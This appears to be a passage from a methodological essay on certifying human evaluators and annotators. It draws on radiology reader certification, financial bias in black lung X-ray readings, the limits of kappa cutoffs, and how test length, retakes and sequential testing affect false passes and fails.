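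CT scans come closer to an independent check. *Radiographic diagnosis of Pneumoconioses by AIR Pneumo-trained physicians* (Nogami, J-P and colleagues, 2020) used them to test one B Reader and three physicians trained by AIR Pneumo, an Asian programme with an exam comparable to the American one. The four read the X-rays of 97 Japanese construction workers who had a CT scan on the same day. The scans showed irregular opacities, a possible sign of asbestos disease, in nine of the workers. The B Reader found five of the nine, and the others found four, three and two. All four missed the same three. Their specificities (the share of disease-free cases read as negative) were between 94% and 100%.

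Nine cases are too few for precise estimates, and some of the opacities may have been too faint to appear on an X-ray. Opacities that faint are a problem for an exam whose answer key also comes from people reading X-rays. If the panel cannot see a case of disease, candidates who miss it lose no points, and the exam counts it as a false positive if a candidate detects it.

### Exams with a confirmed answer

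In other branches of radiology, examiners can find out what the patient had. The National CT Colonography Trial (ACRIN 6664) studied whether radiologists could find bowel polyps on CT scans. Patients also had a colonoscopy, in which a physician looks inside the bowel with a camera. A polyp reported from the scan counted as correct only if colonoscopy found one of similar size in the same segment of the bowel, according to *Effect of artificial intelligence-aided differentiation of adenomatous and non-adenomatous colorectal polyps*.

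The radiologists had to pass a qualification exam before the trial began. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AJR*, all the participants reached a sensitivity of about 90%, meaning that they found about nine in ten positive cases. Barnes (2008), reporting preliminary results for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes one of the trial's researchers as saying that the qualification test could predict performance. The odds of correctly identifying a positive case also rose by a factor of 1.5 for every 50 cases a radiologist had read beyond the training.

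Breast screening offers better evidence on whether test scores predict real work, because readers keep working whether they score well or badly. All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, according to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023). Twice a year they receive a set of 60 cases, with far more cancers than they would meet in practice. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and a biopsy or at least three years of follow-up confirms that the other cases were harmless. PERFORMS has no fixed pass mark. The organisers identify readers whose results fall far below everyone else's, and these "outliers" may receive advice or more training.

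Among 452 readers in England, PERFORMS scores correlated only weakly with results from three years of real screening, from 2013 to 2016. The correlation was 0.18 for the rate at which readers detected cancer, 0.15 for the rate at which they recalled women for further tests, and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. Even a correlation of 0.26 means that test scores account for only about 7% of the variation between readers. But the 56 outliers did worse at work, detecting 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. Over the 5,000 mammograms that a UK reader must read each year, that is a difference of three or four cancers.

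The low correlations don't necessarily mean the test is poor, because the record of real work is noisy as well. Some of the 452 readers had only about 4,500 usable readings in three years. Such a reader would detect about 35 cancers, give or take six by chance. Chance alone would spread such readers' detection rates by about 1.3 per 1,000, not much less than the 1.55 observed across the whole group. Even a perfect test of skill couldn't correlate very strongly with detection rates this noisy.

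American results are weaker still. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, tested 83 radiologists on sets of about 110 mammograms and found correlations with clinical performance of 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity. Neither was statistically significant. The correlations were close to zero for sets with 30 cancers, but the correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 for sets with 15 cancers that were hard to detect. Obvious cancers presumably don't separate good readers from bad ones, because nearly everyone finds them, but it is less clear why having fewer cancers should help. Miglioretti and colleagues obtained the 0.46 by scoring radiologists on the cases that an expert panel thought worth recalling, including some that turned out to be harmless. Expert judgement can therefore be useful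 in an answer key even when the true outcome is known, because a suspicious shadow may deserve a second look even if it proves harmless.

An overall score can also hide useful information. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 41 Australian readers' test results with the change in their real detection rates from the two years before the test to the two years after. Readers with high sensitivity on the test tended to improve (a correlation of 0.69), and so did those with low specificity. An overall measure of how well they told cancers from harmless cases had almost no relationship with improvement. Improvement seems to have depended on which way a reader leaned when unsure. The sample was small, and readers who improved had started from lower detection rates, so part of the change may have been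 a return to normal after a bad spell.

These results suggest that a test with confirmed answers can identify some weak readers, but that it ranks the others only roughly.

### Who pays, and what readers find

Unlike the readers discussed so far, B Readers often have a strong reason to favour one answer, because their classifications decide compensation claims. The US Department of Labor handles miners' claims through the Federal Black Lung Program and pays for the first reading of each miner's X-ray. The miner and the employer can then have other B Readers classify the same X-ray. Physicians charge between $60 and $750 per classification, which takes five to ten minutes.

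Friedman, De and colleagues (2021), in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*, analysed 63,780 classifications made by 264 physicians, all B Readers, for claims filed between 2000 and 2013. They used court decisions to identify who had hired each physician. Physicians ever hired by an employer classified 84.8% of their films as negative for pneumoconiosis, compared with 63.2% for those hired only by the Department of Labor and 51.3% for those ever hired by a miner.

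Thirty physicians had worked for both employers and miners, which makes these groups look more alike than they are. When Friedman and colleagues grouped physicians by who hired them most of the time, 92.6% of readings by the employers' physicians were negative, compared with 58.5% for the Department's and 24.8% for the miners'. After adjustment for factors such as specialty and years in practice, the odds of a negative reading rose by 46% for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a physician's court records that were on the employer's side. If that relationship held across the whole range, the odds would be about 44 times as high for a physician who always worked for employers as for one who never did.

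About 50 physicians found no disease in at least 99% of their readings, and 18 found it in at least 99% of theirs. Differences in the films they read are unlikely to explain this. Employers have the most reason to pay for another reading when the first one was positive, so the films they sent out should have shown more disease than average.

### Payment or selection?

Payment may change what physicians report, or lawyers may choose physicians whose readings already tend to favor their clients. In the second case, every reader could be honest. The B Reader exam allows a good deal of variation among people who pass, and *The NIOSH B Reader Certification Program* (1992) had already noted substantial variability among certified readers. Lawyers who know the readers' habits can hire the ones who suit their clients.

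Physicians whom employers had ever hired found no disease in 77.2% of first readings, which the Department of Labor paid for, and in 90.2% of later ones. If employers had only selected physicians who already leaned towards finding no disease, the two rates should be about the same, so the 13-point gap is evidence that the client also affects readings. But 77.2% is well above the 63.2% for physicians who worked only for the Department, so selection probably explains a good part of the overall difference. Physicians whom miners had hired found no disease in 52.3% of first readings and 48.4% of later ones, so selection seems to account for most of the difference between them and the Department-only physicians.

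This division of the effect is still rough. The physicians who did the most work for employers may have contributed more of the later readings, which would create a gap even if nobody changed their reading habits. A physician who hopes for work from employers also has a reason to favor them when the government is paying.

Lawyers could also withhold unfavorable readings, and the Department of Labor suspected employers' lawyers in particular of doing so. If each B Reader has a 60% chance of reading a borderline film as negative, an employer who commissions three independent readings has a 94% chance of getting at least one negative reading to submit. The submitted evidence would be heavily slanted even if every reader were unbiased. In 2017 the Department began requiring both sides to disclose all the medical evidence they had obtained, but this was too late to affect the claims in this study.

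### The asbestos films

Like miners' employers, lawyers suing on behalf of people exposed to asbestos got the answers they wanted from B Readers. In a 2004 study, Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had six independent chest specialists read 492 X-rays that lawyers had used in these lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* (2004) reports that the lawyers' B Readers had found abnormalities in the lung tissue in 95.9% of the films, but only 4.5% of the specialists' 2,952 readings were positive.

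We can learn little from the 95.9%, because the lawyers had chosen these films for their lawsuits based on the first readings. The 4.5% is more informative, but it does not prove dishonesty either. Suppose that lawyers screen 10,000 workers, of whom 100 have the disease. A reader who finds 90 of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy workers produces 585 positive films, only 15% of which are from workers who have the disease. We would need to know how many films the first readers had rejected to judge whether 4.5% is worse than an honest reader would produce. Attfield and Petsonk mention that letters to the journal criticised the study's design and conclusions.

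Even so, the gap is very large. An editorial published with the study acknowledged that earlier research had found differences of about 30% between readers of chest X-rays, but nothing on this scale. Together with the black lung claims, the study suggests that readers with the same certificate can give extreme readings in either direction.

### Checking readers after they qualify

The B Reader exam assesses a physician's capability "at a single point in time", as Attfield and Petsonk put it, and certification includes no continuing check on the physician's ordinary work. Retesting every five years does little to make up for this, because a physician's only incentive during the exam is to match the experts. A physician whose readings at work are biased towards a client can read neutrally for a few hours and keep the certificate.

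For contested claims, *Chest Radiography*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), NIOSH's parent agency, mostly recommends changes to how the work is organised. It advises choosing readers at random from the largest available pool and fixing their number in advance, so that nobody can keep commissioning readings until they get one they like. At least two readers should classify each film without knowing who is paying. If their classifications fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold, a third reader classifies the film and the middle classification counts. The CDC also recommends including films with known classifications, which serve as gold items, and telling readers that such films are included but not which ones they are.

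Enforcement has been much weaker than this. NIOSH refers complaints about individual B Readers to state medical boards, though it says readers in the Black Lung Program may face a quality review if their classifications appear inaccurate. UIC's *Study reveals bias among doctors who classify X-rays* (2021) describes a NIOSH rule under which a reader would lose certification only after three independent investigations of complaints. Friedman and colleagues suggest regularly analysing the claims data instead. This would take little work, and it could identify, without an exam, a physician who finds disease in fewer than 1% of claims when colleagues find it in a third.

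AI annotators rarely work for one side of a dispute, but their pay can still discourage careful judgement, for example when payment per task rewards speed. A vendor whose client dislikes having many responses flagged as unsafe also has a reason to prefer annotators who flag few, and could find them among people who all passed the same test. Unannounced gold items can reveal this tendency if enough of them are borderline, because lenient and strict annotators usually give clear cases the same label.

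## What does a kappa cutoff measure?

Two of the projects described earlier set their pass marks as kappa values. Hao and colleagues required 0.75 from the annotators of their moral dilemmas, and the study of Bangladesh's July uprising required 0.65. Both numbers fall in ranges that researchers have long treated as respectable. Those ranges come from a few publications on how to describe data, not on how to decide whether to hire a particular person.

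### The origin of the standard cutoffs

The most familiar ranges come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. The kappas were about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". The investigators who collected the data wanted to compare how common the disease was in different places, and neither neurologist's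 job depended on the result.

The cutoffs of 0.800 and 0.667 come from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for content analysis, where researchers draw conclusions from texts that coders have sorted into categories. *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey of agreement statistics in computational linguistics, traces how these cutoffs spread. In 1980 Krippendorff treated values above 0.8 as good and allowed tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. An influential 1996 paper by Jean Carletta brought this rule to computational linguistics, where researchers began aiming for 0.8 and settling for 0.67. Krippendorff had been very cautious about the lower cutoff, and by 2004 he called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio call deciding what counts as adequate agreement "little more than a black art".

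McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, argued that the older labels made poor agreement sound good, and proposed stricter ones for health research. Kappa from 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate", and anything below 0.60 is inadequate. McHugh justified this partly by squaring kappa to estimate how much of the data is reliable, which is hard to accept. In the first section's example, a candidate and a panel agreed on 88 of 100 responses, and kappa was 0.625. Squaring it gives 39%, but if the panel was right throughout, 88% of the candidate's labels were correct.

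The Bangladesh study's cutoff of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "moderate" to McHugh, and "good" on the statistician Douglas Altman's version of the scale, which Bland prefers. It is just below the minimum Krippendorff would accept for a tentative conclusion.

Cutoffs and their meanings can also change as people repeat them. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI models that judge medical answers, describes a kappa of 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement among human annotators. It cites McHugh, who called that level moderate. It also says that many texts argue for a minimum kappa of 0.80, again citing McHugh, but McHugh had written that many texts recommend 80% *agreement*, which is a much weaker requirement than a kappa of 0.80 when most items belong to one category.

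### Judging data and judging people

Krippendorff asks whether other coders following the same written instructions would produce the same data. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff says that coders should be freely replaceable by others with similar qualifications. Choosing coders who know each other well, or giving them undocumented training, produces deceptively high agreement. In a study that tests whether data can be reproduced, a low agreement score (alpha) is a reason to recheck the instructions, whereas a low score in a qualification test counts against the candidate.

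Kappa also treats the two labellers alike, so it would be the same if the candidate and the panel swapped all their labels. This makes sense in a reliability study, where neither labeller is the standard, but a tester needs to know in which direction a candidate differs from the reference.

McHugh comes closest to discussing certification, with a laboratory study of spoiled blood samples. The researchers chose one person's readings as the standard and compared five technicians' readings with them, and the kappas were only moderate. McHugh asks how a laboratory director could tell whether the readings were good or the technicians needed more training, and concludes that kappa does not provide enough information to decide. Someone setting a pass mark for evaluators faces almost the same decision. Bland writes that kappa is hard to interpret in terms of the precision of a single observation.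 Someone who certifies evaluators at a kappa of 0.75 can't infer from it how likely an evaluator's next label is to match the experts'.

### The same agreement with different kappas

One reason is that kappa depends on prevalence. Suppose three tests each contain 100 responses. In each one, the candidate and the panel flag the same number of responses as unsafe, and they agree on whether 88 of the 100 are unsafe. The tests differ only in how many responses the panel flags.

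| Panel flags | Both say unsafe | They disagree | Both say safe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 12 | 44 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 14 | 12 | 74 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.185 |

The first candidate would pass at 0.75, and the third would fail any cutoff mentioned so far. In 1990 the physician Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti called results like the third a paradox, because agreement is high but kappa is low. They proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately.

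Artstein and Poesio reply that the low value is justified. When one category is very common, even random labels in the right proportions will mostly match and mostly be correct, so two people can show that they can tell the categories apart only by agreeing on the rare one. The statistician Werner Vach also argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence is not a defect.

When the candidate and the panel flag equally often, kappa equals the share of the panel's unsafe items that the candidate flags minus the share of the panel's safe items that the candidate flags. For the three tests, this is 88% − 12%, 70% − 7.5% and 25% − 6.5%. The third candidate found only two of the eight unsafe responses, so 88% agreement is not a good reason to hire them to find unsafe responses.

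But the three candidates in the table differ in ability, which is why the example favours kappa's defenders. A candidate who always flags 90% of the unsafe responses and 10% of the safe ones will agree with the panel on 90% of items, whatever the mix. Their kappa, however, is 0.80 when half the items are unsafe, 0.72 when 20% are, 0.54 at 8% and 0.24 at 2%. With a cutoff of 0.75, they would pass the first test and fail the other three, even though their ability is the same in all four.

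The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in the quality of the labels. When 2% of responses are unsafe, only about one in six of this candidate's flags is correct, so a dataset made of those flags would be poor. The defenders therefore seem right when the goal is to assess data, but certification assesses people, and there the critics seem right. A kappa cutoff for certification is only meaningful for a stated mix of items. A tester can give every candidate the same mix, but can't then borrow a cutoff from a project that used a different one.

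Liu and colleagues recently had three AI models judge whether medical answers suggested various things to the patient. On whether an answer recommended laboratory tests or a specialist, Llama and OLMo agreed 97.58% of the time, but their kappa was 0.000. They agreed so often because all the models answered "no" in nearly every case. On whether an answer suggested managing symptoms at home, OLMo and the third model, Qwen, agreed only 79.00% of the time, but their kappa was 0.480. A tester who ranked the pairs by agreement rate would choose Llama and OLMo, even though they hadn't shown that they could pick out the same answers.

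*The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a health-care study, shows the same pattern among people. Eight raters assessed extracts from medical records, and on one item they reached 97% agreement with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027. On five other items, all the raters gave the same answer every time, and the researchers could not estimate kappa because expected agreement was also 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero. A qualification test in which every response is safe would have the same problem.

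### When the candidate flags more or less than the panel

Kappa also changes when the candidate and the panel flag responses at different rates. Suppose the panel flags 20 of 100 responses and agreement is again 88%. A lenient candidate who flags only 8, all of them among the panel's 20, has a kappa of 0.52. A strict candidate who flags all 20 and another 12 has a kappa of 0.69. The strict candidate scores higher because their expected chance agreement with the panel is lower (61%, compared with 75% for the lenient candidate).

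The strict candidate still fails at 0.75, and could not have passed with 32 flags. When the panel flags 20 items, someone who flags 32 can do no better than to include all 20, as this candidate did. The cutoff therefore implicitly requires candidates to flag about as many items as the panel. The tester may want that requirement, but should choose it deliberately.

Unlike kappa, alpha calculates chance agreement from the two labellers' pooled labels. Kappa is slightly higher than alpha when labellers lean in opposite directions, which some statisticians consider a flaw. Artstein and Poesio defend this behaviour with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but when they do agree, their advice deserves more confidence. The choice rarely matters much in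 practice, and for the strict candidate alpha is also 0.69.

Comparing the flag rates directly is more useful. Landis and Koch did this with the neurologists, separating how often each used a category from whether they agreed about individual patients. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients as certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist only 44. This difference in strictness explained much of the disagreement, but it can't be seen from the kappa of 0.21 alone.

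### Ordered scales

On a five-point quality scale, ordinary kappa counts a 4 as just as wrong as a 1 when the reference is 5. Cohen introduced a weighted version for ordered scales in 1968, as Banerjee and colleagues (1999) note in their review *Beyond kappa*. The tester gives each pair of labels a distance, with 0 for a match, and averages the distances between the candidate's labels and the reference labels. The tester then works out the average distance that chance would produce, given how often each labeller used each point on the scale:

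weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average distance / expected average distance)

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the distances, and the choice can matter more than the candidate's ability. The neurologists differed on 85 of the Winnipeg patients, but by only one step on 64 of them. If the distance is the number of steps between two classes, their kappa rises from 0.21 to 0.38. If it is the square of that number, so that a three-step difference counts nine times as much as a one-step difference, kappa is 0.52, and the same diagnoses now show "moderate" rather than "fair" agreement.

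In a worked example in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, four observers rated a dozen items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are unordered categories, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers, so whether the data meet the 0.800 standard depends on how the analyst interprets the scale. Bland notes that merging neighbouring points on an ordered scale also tends to raise kappa, because most errors are between neighbours. A tester who counts "good" and "very good" as the same answer will therefore usually pass more people at the same cutoff.

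Weighting is still sensible for scales, since a small disagreement is better than a large one. But an outsider can learn very little from a pass mark of 0.75 on a five-point scale unless the tester also publishes the weights.

### PABAK and Gwet's coefficients

Some researchers try to avoid the prevalence problem by changing the correction for chance. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) assumes that labellers would agree on half of all yes-or-no items by chance, whatever the items are. It therefore equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, and all three candidates in the table above have a PABAK of 0.76. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine*, a study of neck examinations, describes PABAK as more robust than Cohen's kappa because of this adjustment. But PABAK contains no information that the agreement rate doesn't. On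 the test with eight unsafe responses, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the panel 92% of the time and have a PABAK of 0.84.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which assumes that people guess only on items they find hard. If nearly all items clearly belong to one category, little of the agreement should be due to luck. For yes-or-no labels, AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two labellers' flag rates. Expected agreement is 50% when q is one half and shrinks towards zero as flags become rare, whereas in Cohen's kappa it grows towards 100%. AC2 is a weighted version for ordered scales, so it also requires a choice of weights.

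AC1 rises as the candidates find a smaller share of the unsafe responses. It is 0.76 for the first candidate in the table, 0.82 for the second and 0.86 for the third. The candidate who flags nothing on the third test gets 0.91.

AC1 can still be useful for some purposes. If trained coders know the answer to most items, Cohen's correction may subtract too much, and McHugh suggests that researchers can rely on percent agreement when raters are well trained and unlikely to guess. A tester can't assume that a candidate knows the answers, because the test is meant to find out whether the candidate can tell safe from unsafe. Of these coefficients, Cohen's kappa is the safest for screening out people who label almost everything "safe", but it still combines two different kinds of mistake into one number.

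### Missed harms and false alarms

For a safety test, it is better to report the two kinds of disagreement separately. The *miss rate* is the share of the reference's unsafe items that the candidate labels safe, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of the reference's safe items that the candidate labels unsafe. The two candidates below took the same test of 100 responses, 20 of which the panel had flagged as unsafe.

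| | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 84% | 0.615 |
| Candidate B | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 90% | 0.615 |

A and B have identical kappas, although A missed none of the harmful responses and B missed half. B has a higher agreement rate, PABAK and AC1. A project that chose between them by kappa would see no difference, and one that used any of the other three measures would hire the person who misses more harmful responses.

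Which candidate is better depends on what the labels are for. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever evaluators flag, B's misses could leave harmful behaviour in place, while A's false alarms could make the model refuse harmless requests. If a second person reviews everything the first one flags, false alarms take up some of the reviewer's time, but nobody reviews the misses. The tester can set a separate limit for each error, such as a miss rate of at most 10% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. Unlike a kappa cutoff, these limits require the same skill from evaluators when the share of unsafe items changes, as long as the items are about equally difficult.

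Separate rates require enough safe and unsafe responses. With eight unsafe responses, one miss changes the miss rate by 12.5 percentage points, so a test may need a much higher share of unsafe responses than ordinary work contains. Any mistakes in the reference labels also affect both rates.

Even a false-alarm rate can hide a pattern in the errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared AI models' toxicity labels for 1.25 million news comments with the majority vote of crowd raters. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of the comments, and the crowd flagged 7.6%. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku apparently treated addressing someone directly as attacking them.

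This kind of error can reverse a study's conclusion without lowering kappa much. Yue and Vance had Haiku rate the toxicity of a sample of the comments from 0 to 100, then counted its highest-rated comments as toxic, matching the number the crowd had flagged. They did much the same with Gemma, an open model from Google. Haiku agreed with the crowd better, with a kappa of 0.31 against Gemma's 0.26. But the crowd's labels showed toxicity falling by 0.16 percentage points with each level of depth in a reply thread, and Gemma's showed a fall of 0.22 points, whereas Haiku's showed a rise of 0.23. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

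The labellers here were AI models, but a person who reads every "you" as hostile would produce the same pattern. A tester who suspects such a habit can include harmless items likely to trigger it, such as friendly replies full of "you", and calculate the false-alarm rate for those items separately.

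## How many test items are needed, and where should the pass mark lie?

A test score uses a few dozen answers to estimate how often a candidate would agree with the reference labels over thousands of items. Some weak candidates will therefore pass by luck (a *false pass*), and some good ones will fail (a *false fail*). Moving the pass mark reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other, as Zieky and Perie explain in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, published by the testing organisation ETS. Reducing both errors takes a better test, usually a longer one.

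### What 27 out of 31 can establish

Meta's 31-question test for Llama 2 annotators, which candidates passed with 27 or more matches, shows how large the two errors can be. Suppose that a good candidate agrees with the reference on 90% of items in the long run, and a weak one on 80%. (These rates are assumptions for the example, not Meta's.) If the questions are a random sample of the work, the chance of exactly k matches is

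P(k) = C(31, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(31 − k)

where p is the candidate's long-run agreement rate and C(31, k) is the number of ways to pick which k questions match. Adding up P(27) to P(31) gives the chance of passing. It is 23% for the weak candidate and 81% for the good one, so the false-pass rate is 23% and the false-fail rate is 19%. Someone in between, at 85%, has a 49% chance.

| Questions | Matches needed | Weak candidates who pass | Good candidates who fail |
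|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 51% | 27% |
| 31 | 27 | 23% | 19% |
| 31 | 28 | 11% | 38% |
| 100 | 87 | 5% | 12% |
| 200 | 174 | under 1% | 7% |

Raising the pass mark by one question halves the false passes and doubles the false fails. Using 100 items at about the same percentage reduces both, though false fails decrease slowly because the 87% pass mark is close to the good candidate's true rate.

*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites a project that required at least 70% on three screening questions, which means getting all three right. The paper objects that people who fail such a screen have worked without pay. Longer tests make this worse unless the tester pays for the time, so any calculation of test length should include payment.

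### Retakes

If a weak candidate takes the 31-question test three times, with new questions each time and no improvement, the chance of passing at least once is 54% (1 − 0.77³). The good candidate's chance rises to 99%. Allowing retakes therefore makes a test more lenient, even if the pass mark stays the same.

The tester could instead add the three attempts together and require 81 matches out of 93, which is the same percentage. About 5% of weak candidates and 86% of good ones would then pass. A rule that counts only the best attempt ignores most of the information in the three.

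Combining results across attempts is unfair to people who learn between them. In *VQA Therapy* (2023), 20 crowd workers marked the parts of images that answers referred to. The researchers reviewed ten random tasks from each worker, gave feedback where necessary, and repeated the process twice. Twelve workers passed without issues after the first review, 18 after the second and all 20 after the third. The researchers' description suggests that they judged everyone afresh each time. If so, luck alone would have left the number near 12, so most of the improvement was probably real.

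It seems sensible to discard the earlier score when a candidate has had training in between, and to combine the scores when the candidate has simply tried again. The 90-day wait after failing the B Reader exam at least gives physicians time to study. A retake also needs fresh items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that gold questions from a small pool get repeated and workers flag them.

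### How precise is a kappa of 0.75?

Kappa is less precise than the agreement rate behind it, because the correction for chance magnifies the error. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a dental imaging study, gives a standard approximation for the half-width of a 95% confidence interval:

half-width ≈ 1.96 × √(Po × (1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement, Pe the agreement expected by chance, and n the number of items. With 50 items, half of them unsafe, and a kappa of 0.75, expected agreement is 0.5 and observed agreement is 0.875, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.047 / 0.5, or about 0.18. The interval runs from 0.57 to 0.93, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Hao and colleagues used 50 items and a cutoff of 0.75 for the annotators of their moral dilemmas.

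Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items. By the same formula, a tester needs 168 balanced items to estimate a kappa of 0.75 to within 0.10. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives 784 as the number of items needed to estimate a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05. A study of health workers in Benin, *The accuracy of recording malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) results*, was designed to use up to 236 tests per worker to get an interval no wider than 0.2 in total. Those tests could accumulate over several months of ordinary work, but someone hiring annotators usually can't wait that long.

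But a tester only needs a low chance of passing people who are much too weak, not a precise estimate of every candidate's kappa. *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, by He, Baker and colleagues, calculates this chance by simulation. They built large sets of roughly balanced yes-or-no labels with a known kappa, drew 100,000 random samples from each set, and counted how often a sample's kappa exceeded the cutoff. The table shows their results for a cutoff of 0.75.

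| True kappa | 60 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| 0.65 | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.55 | 2.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

Sixty items are enough to exclude nearly everyone who is far below the mark, but not those just below it.

Researchers disagree about whether this is good enough. Eagan and colleagues ran simulations and counted it as an error whenever the true kappa was below the cutoff but the sample's was above it. They wanted this to happen no more than 5% of the time, and concluded that samples smaller than 400, or 2,000 in a later paper, were inadequate. In response, He and colleagues argue that it hardly matters if a true kappa of 0.69 passes as 0.71. They also suggest tolerating errors up to 20% of the time, by analogy with the usual standard for statistical power.

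The first part of this reply is convincing for hiring, since an evaluator at 0.69 is nearly as useful as one at 0.71. The 20% is harder to justify. Like Eagan and colleagues' 5%, it is a convention borrowed from another problem, and neither figure reflects how much harm a bad evaluator would do.

### Choosing more informative items

Items that everyone labels correctly lengthen a test without helping to distinguish good candidates from weak ones. Suppose that half of the items in ordinary work are like this, and that weak candidates match the reference on 60% of the other half and good candidates on 80%. Their overall match rates are then 80% and 90%. A test with 15 easy items, 16 hard ones and a pass mark of 27 passes 17% of weak candidates and fails 20% of good ones. A test with 31 hard items and a pass mark of 22 passes 14% of weak candidates and fails 7% of good ones.

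The pass mark had to fall from 87% to 71%, which might look like a lower standard to an outsider. The benefit also depends on hard items having reliable reference labels. If an item is hard because experts disagree about it, good candidates may do no better on it than weak ones.

Rare categories cause a similar problem. When few items are unsafe, agreement on the safe ones determines most of the overall agreement rate, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix show in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025).

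The solution is to *stratify* the test, which means fixing the number of items from each category instead of taking whatever a random sample contains. For example, a careful candidate might miss 10% of unsafe responses and a careless one 30%. If only eight of 100 test responses are unsafe, a limit of one miss would pass 26% of careless candidates and fail 19% of careful ones. If 50 of the 100 are unsafe, a limit of nine misses would pass 4% of careless candidates and fail 2% of careful ones. The second test measures false alarms less precisely because it has 50 safe responses instead of 92, but 50 is still a reasonable number.

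Candidates are more likely to fail by bad luck when each kind of mistake has its own limit, as on the five-part B Reader exam. Zieky and Perie note that the least reliable section then decides who passes. They recommend letting strengths offset weaknesses where this makes sense, but not where each skill is indispensable. For example, reading English well doesn't make up for being unable to speak it. Safety evaluation is more like this example, because never raising a false alarm doesn't make up for missing half of the harmful responses.

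A candidate's agreement rate on a stratified test also doesn't apply to ordinary work, but the tester can calculate the rate that would. If 2% of responses in ordinary work are unsafe, a candidate who misses 10% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would agree with the reference on about 95% of items (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95).

Kappa estimates become especially imprecise when the test isn't stratified. If only five of 50 items are unsafe, the half-width of the interval around a kappa of 0.75 grows from 0.18 to 0.32. The interval then extends past 1, the maximum possible kappa, so the approximation is no longer valid and the tester should simulate the test instead.

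### Stopping when the answer is clear

Some candidates are clearly good or bad after 30 items, while others are still hard to judge after 100. In a *sequential test*, the tester checks the evidence after every item and stops once it is strong enough to pass or fail the candidate. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method in the 1940s.

For the earlier candidates with long-run rates of 90% and 80%, the tester updates a ratio after each item. The ratio measures how much more likely the answers so far would be from the good candidate than from the weak one. It starts at 1. A match multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The candidate passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19, which keeps both error rates at about 5%.

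Someone who matches the first 25 items passes immediately, while someone with five mismatches among the first nine fails. One mismatch cancels about six matches. Good and weak candidates both need between 60 and 75 items on average, whereas a fixed-length test needs about 135 to achieve the same error rates. The saving is smallest for borderline candidates. A candidate whose true match rate is 85% needs 100 or more items on average, and occasionally far more, so the tester should set a maximum.

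This approach reduces the time that hopeless candidates spend on unpaid tests, but it takes more preparation, because the tester needs a large pool of items in random order and software that scores each answer immediately.

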